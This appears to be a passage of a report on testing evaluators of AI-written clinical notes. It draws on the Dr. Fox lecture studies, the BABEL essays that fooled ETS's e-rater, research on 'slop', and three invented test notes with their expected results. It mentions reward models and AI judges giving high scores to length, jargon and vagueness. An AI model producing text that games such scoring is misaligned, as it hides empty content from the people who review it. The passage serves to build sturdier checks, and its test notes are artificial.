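| Expressive | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Expressive | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Expressive | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was flat, students rated the fullest lecture well above the other two. When the delivery was expressive, the ratings did not differ significantly, although students scored higher on the test after the fuller lectures. With only about 35 students per lecture, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings, such as that between 58.0 and 53.9.

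The expressive style raised test scores as well as the lecturer's ratings. Students who saw the expressive lecture with 4 teaching points scored as well as those who saw the flat one with 26, either because they learned more or, as Ware and Williams suggest, because they tried harder on the test.

Strømsø describes a 1982 reanalysis by Marsh and Ware, which split the total rating into at least five components. Expressiveness affected students' ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while content affected their ratings of the lecturer's knowledge. The total rating did not show these separate effects, much as a PDQI-9 total does not separate form from content. When students expected a reward for good test results, only the content of the lecture mattered.

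In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original film to new groups of students. The students again gave high ratings, but when asked directly whether they had learned anything, most said no. By Strømsø's reading, about 30% said yes. Participants who already knew some game theory said the content was meaningless, though they still found Dr. Fox entertaining. A form for rating clinical notes should likewise ask directly what the reader learned about the patient, and the raters should know the specialty.

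### Essays that fooled a scoring program

For years, essay-scoring software judged writing by features that merely tend to accompany good writing, such as length and uncommon words. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program built to exploit this. Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, and three undergraduates wrote the program in 2014. It turns up to three keywords into a mostly grammatical but nonsensical essay. One essay that received the highest possible score contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

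Perelman submitted the essays to a practice website for the GRE, an American graduate school admission test. E-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. Of the 38 essays it scored, 16 got a 6, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4. Longer essays tended to score higher, according to the list on Perelman's *BABEL Generator* page. The four essays that got a 4 had between 481 and 536 words, while every essay that got a 6 had at least 896. E-rater did not score one other essay because, at 1,071 words, it was over the limit.

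ETS researchers responded with a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays and scored them with e-rater. The 2014 version gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none set off its existing warnings. The 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores, but still much higher than the essays deserved. The researchers then trained a classifier on e-rater's own measurements of each essay. In a test, it correctly classified all 21,851 BABEL essays and all 19,409 real ones.

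It also raised few false alarms. Among 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 90 according to the paper's detailed results (the abstract says 76). Human graders had given all but one of those the lowest mark or no mark. A patent by Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2023) covers the method. ETS also has a good safeguard against nonsense earning a high grade in important exams. A person grades the essay too, and a large disagreement sends it to further human graders.

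Perelman objects that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, because no student can run the generator in an exam. Students can still memorize long words and pad their sentences, and Perelman expects the detector to miss that. The evidence mostly supports this objection. E-rater's vocabulary measure alone completely separated the BABEL essays from the real ones, so the classifier could succeed by recognizing BABEL's strange words without detecting a lack of meaning. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that essays that are only partly nonsense would be harder to identify.

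They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between pairs of words in an essay. It separated BABEL essays from real ones well on four exam tasks and less well on the fifth. The measure would be little use against note B, the telephone note made up of generic phrases, because words like "history", "medication" and "diagnosis" are related in meaning.

A person can tell from a sentence or two that a BABEL essay is nonsense, and a current language model probably can too. Note B is a harder test because every phrase in it makes sense. AI judges have given high marks to uninformative answers. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) cites related research in which reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training, gave too much weight to length, jargon and vagueness.

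### Measuring thin and formulaic text

"Slop" is a popular word for generic, low-quality text that seems to come from AI. Shaib and colleagues asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define it, and sorted their answers into seven faults. The two closest to emptiness are low density (little substance for the length) and irrelevance. Three professional copy-editors then marked these faults in news articles and short answers to search queries.

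The three editors barely agreed about which of the 55 texts they all read were slop. Kappa for the three pairs of editors was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. They agreed more about where the faults were. In the news articles, 64% to 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's.

The editors' agreement on low density looks good by Gwet's AC1 (0.55) but poor by kappa (0.17). As with the Melbourne ratings of emergency notes, most of the agreement is on texts where nobody saw a problem. The published figures imply that at least one of the three editors marked low density in 27 of the 55 texts, but all of them did in only about three.

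Language models did no better. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the editors' guide and judged which texts were slop, but their agreement with the editors (kappa) was between −0.01 and 0.03. They called 3% to 8% of the texts slop, while the editors called about 35% slop.

When GPT-5 looked for one fault at a time, it did no better than chance at identifying which news articles the editors had found faults in. It marked something in 80% of the articles and the editors did in 82%, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that the two largely agreed about which articles had faults. But the editors had marked a fault in 81% of the articles GPT-5 picked, and picking articles at random would have given about 82%. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator should test that before relying on one.

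Density, counted as claims per word, is also a poor measure for clinical notes, which are often terse. Note B, with six claims in 16 words, is denser than note A, the complete telephone note, which states ten facts in 44 words.

Formulaic phrasing is easier to measure. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024), an earlier paper by Shaib's group, defines a *syntactic template* as a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a collection of texts. A program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, then counts repeated sequences of four to eight labels. Because the program ignores the words and compares only their labels, it could reveal that an AI scribe reuses the same sentence patterns in notes on fifty different patients, even if the vocabulary changes.

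But good clinical notes are formulaic too. "Allergic to penicillin" and "Allergic to latex" have the same grammar, and the one word that differs is what the next doctor needs to know. A template count could help a reviewer choose which notes to read, but it can't show that a note is empty.

### Three test notes

A hospital can test its evaluators with a few clinical notes that it knows to be deficient. The three notes below were written for this report, and nobody has yet tried them on real evaluators. Each is supposed to describe the invented telephone call about chest tightness.

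The first is note B. The second is a good note that belongs to another patient:

> Note E: Painful right ankle for three days after a fall. Swollen, but able to walk. Takes metformin. Allergic to latex. Suspected sprain. Plan: rest, ice and a support bandage. Patient to call back if unable to put weight on it.

The third is note A with its assessment removed:

> Note F: Chest tightness on climbing stairs for two weeks, eased by rest. Takes ramipril. Takes ibuprofen daily. Allergic to penicillin. Father had a heart attack at 52. Plan: ECG and urgent clinic referral. Patient to call an ambulance if pain occurs at rest.

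The evaluator should also receive note A and pass it, since otherwise an evaluator could succeed by flagging everything. The table shows the correct result for each type of evaluator.

| Evaluator | Note B, generic | Note E, another patient | Note F, no assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician or AI judge with only the note | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Clinician or AI judge with the note and the call | Flag | Flag | Flag |
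| Faithfulness metric | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Coverage metric | 0% | 0% | 90%, with the suspected angina missing |

The table omits a check for copied text because that check should pass all three notes, unless the patient's record already contains similar notes.

If a clinician or AI judge passes **note B**, they are probably checking whether its statements are true but not whether they help the next doctor. A faithfulness metric that gives note B 100% is working correctly, but the hospital also needs a check for usefulness.

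Note E tests whether an evaluator uses the source. It is specific and well organized, so a clinician who sees only the note has no reason to object. If an evaluator with access to the call passes note E, its accuracy and thoroughness scores for every other note are suspect, because they may only reflect how plausible the notes sound. The test note should contain no names or dates, because the evaluator could use them to catch the mismatch with the call without comparing the medical content.

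**Note F** tests whether an evaluator detects missing synthesis. An evaluator that passes it may be treating the plan as proof that the note contains a diagnosis. A coverage metric should list the missing diagnosis, but a hospital that accepts any note with at least 80% coverage would still accept note F. Evaluators should also have to give a reason, because an AI judge could correctly flag note F, but only for being too short, without detecting the missing diagnosis.

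One consultation is too few for a reliable result. A hospital could make the same three kinds of note for each of ten consultations and mix them with ordinary notes, so that human raters don't know which ones are tests. An evaluator that catches all ten generic notes could still have a true detection rate as low as 74% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With 30 consultations and no misses, that limit rises to about 90%.

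### Notes that are only partly empty

An evaluator has to pass this test to be useful, but passing is not enough, because real AI notes are rarely as bad as note B. The best AI judge in Fox and colleagues' experiment might well catch all three test notes, yet it caught only 37% of the notes with one fact deleted. A developer who knows the test notes could also build a check that recognizes them and little else, just as the BABEL detector may recognize little besides strange vocabulary, so hospitals should write their own test notes and keep them private.

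A harder version of the test could follow Ware and Williams, who reduced the content of their lectures in stages. A tester could start with note A, replace its facts one by one with generic phrases, so that "Allergic to penicillin" becomes "Allergies discussed", and save the versions with ten, seven, four and one of the original facts. All four would be similar in length and tone. If an AI judge gives the first three versions the same score and marks down only the last, it can catch a note like B but would miss one that has lost more than half of its facts.
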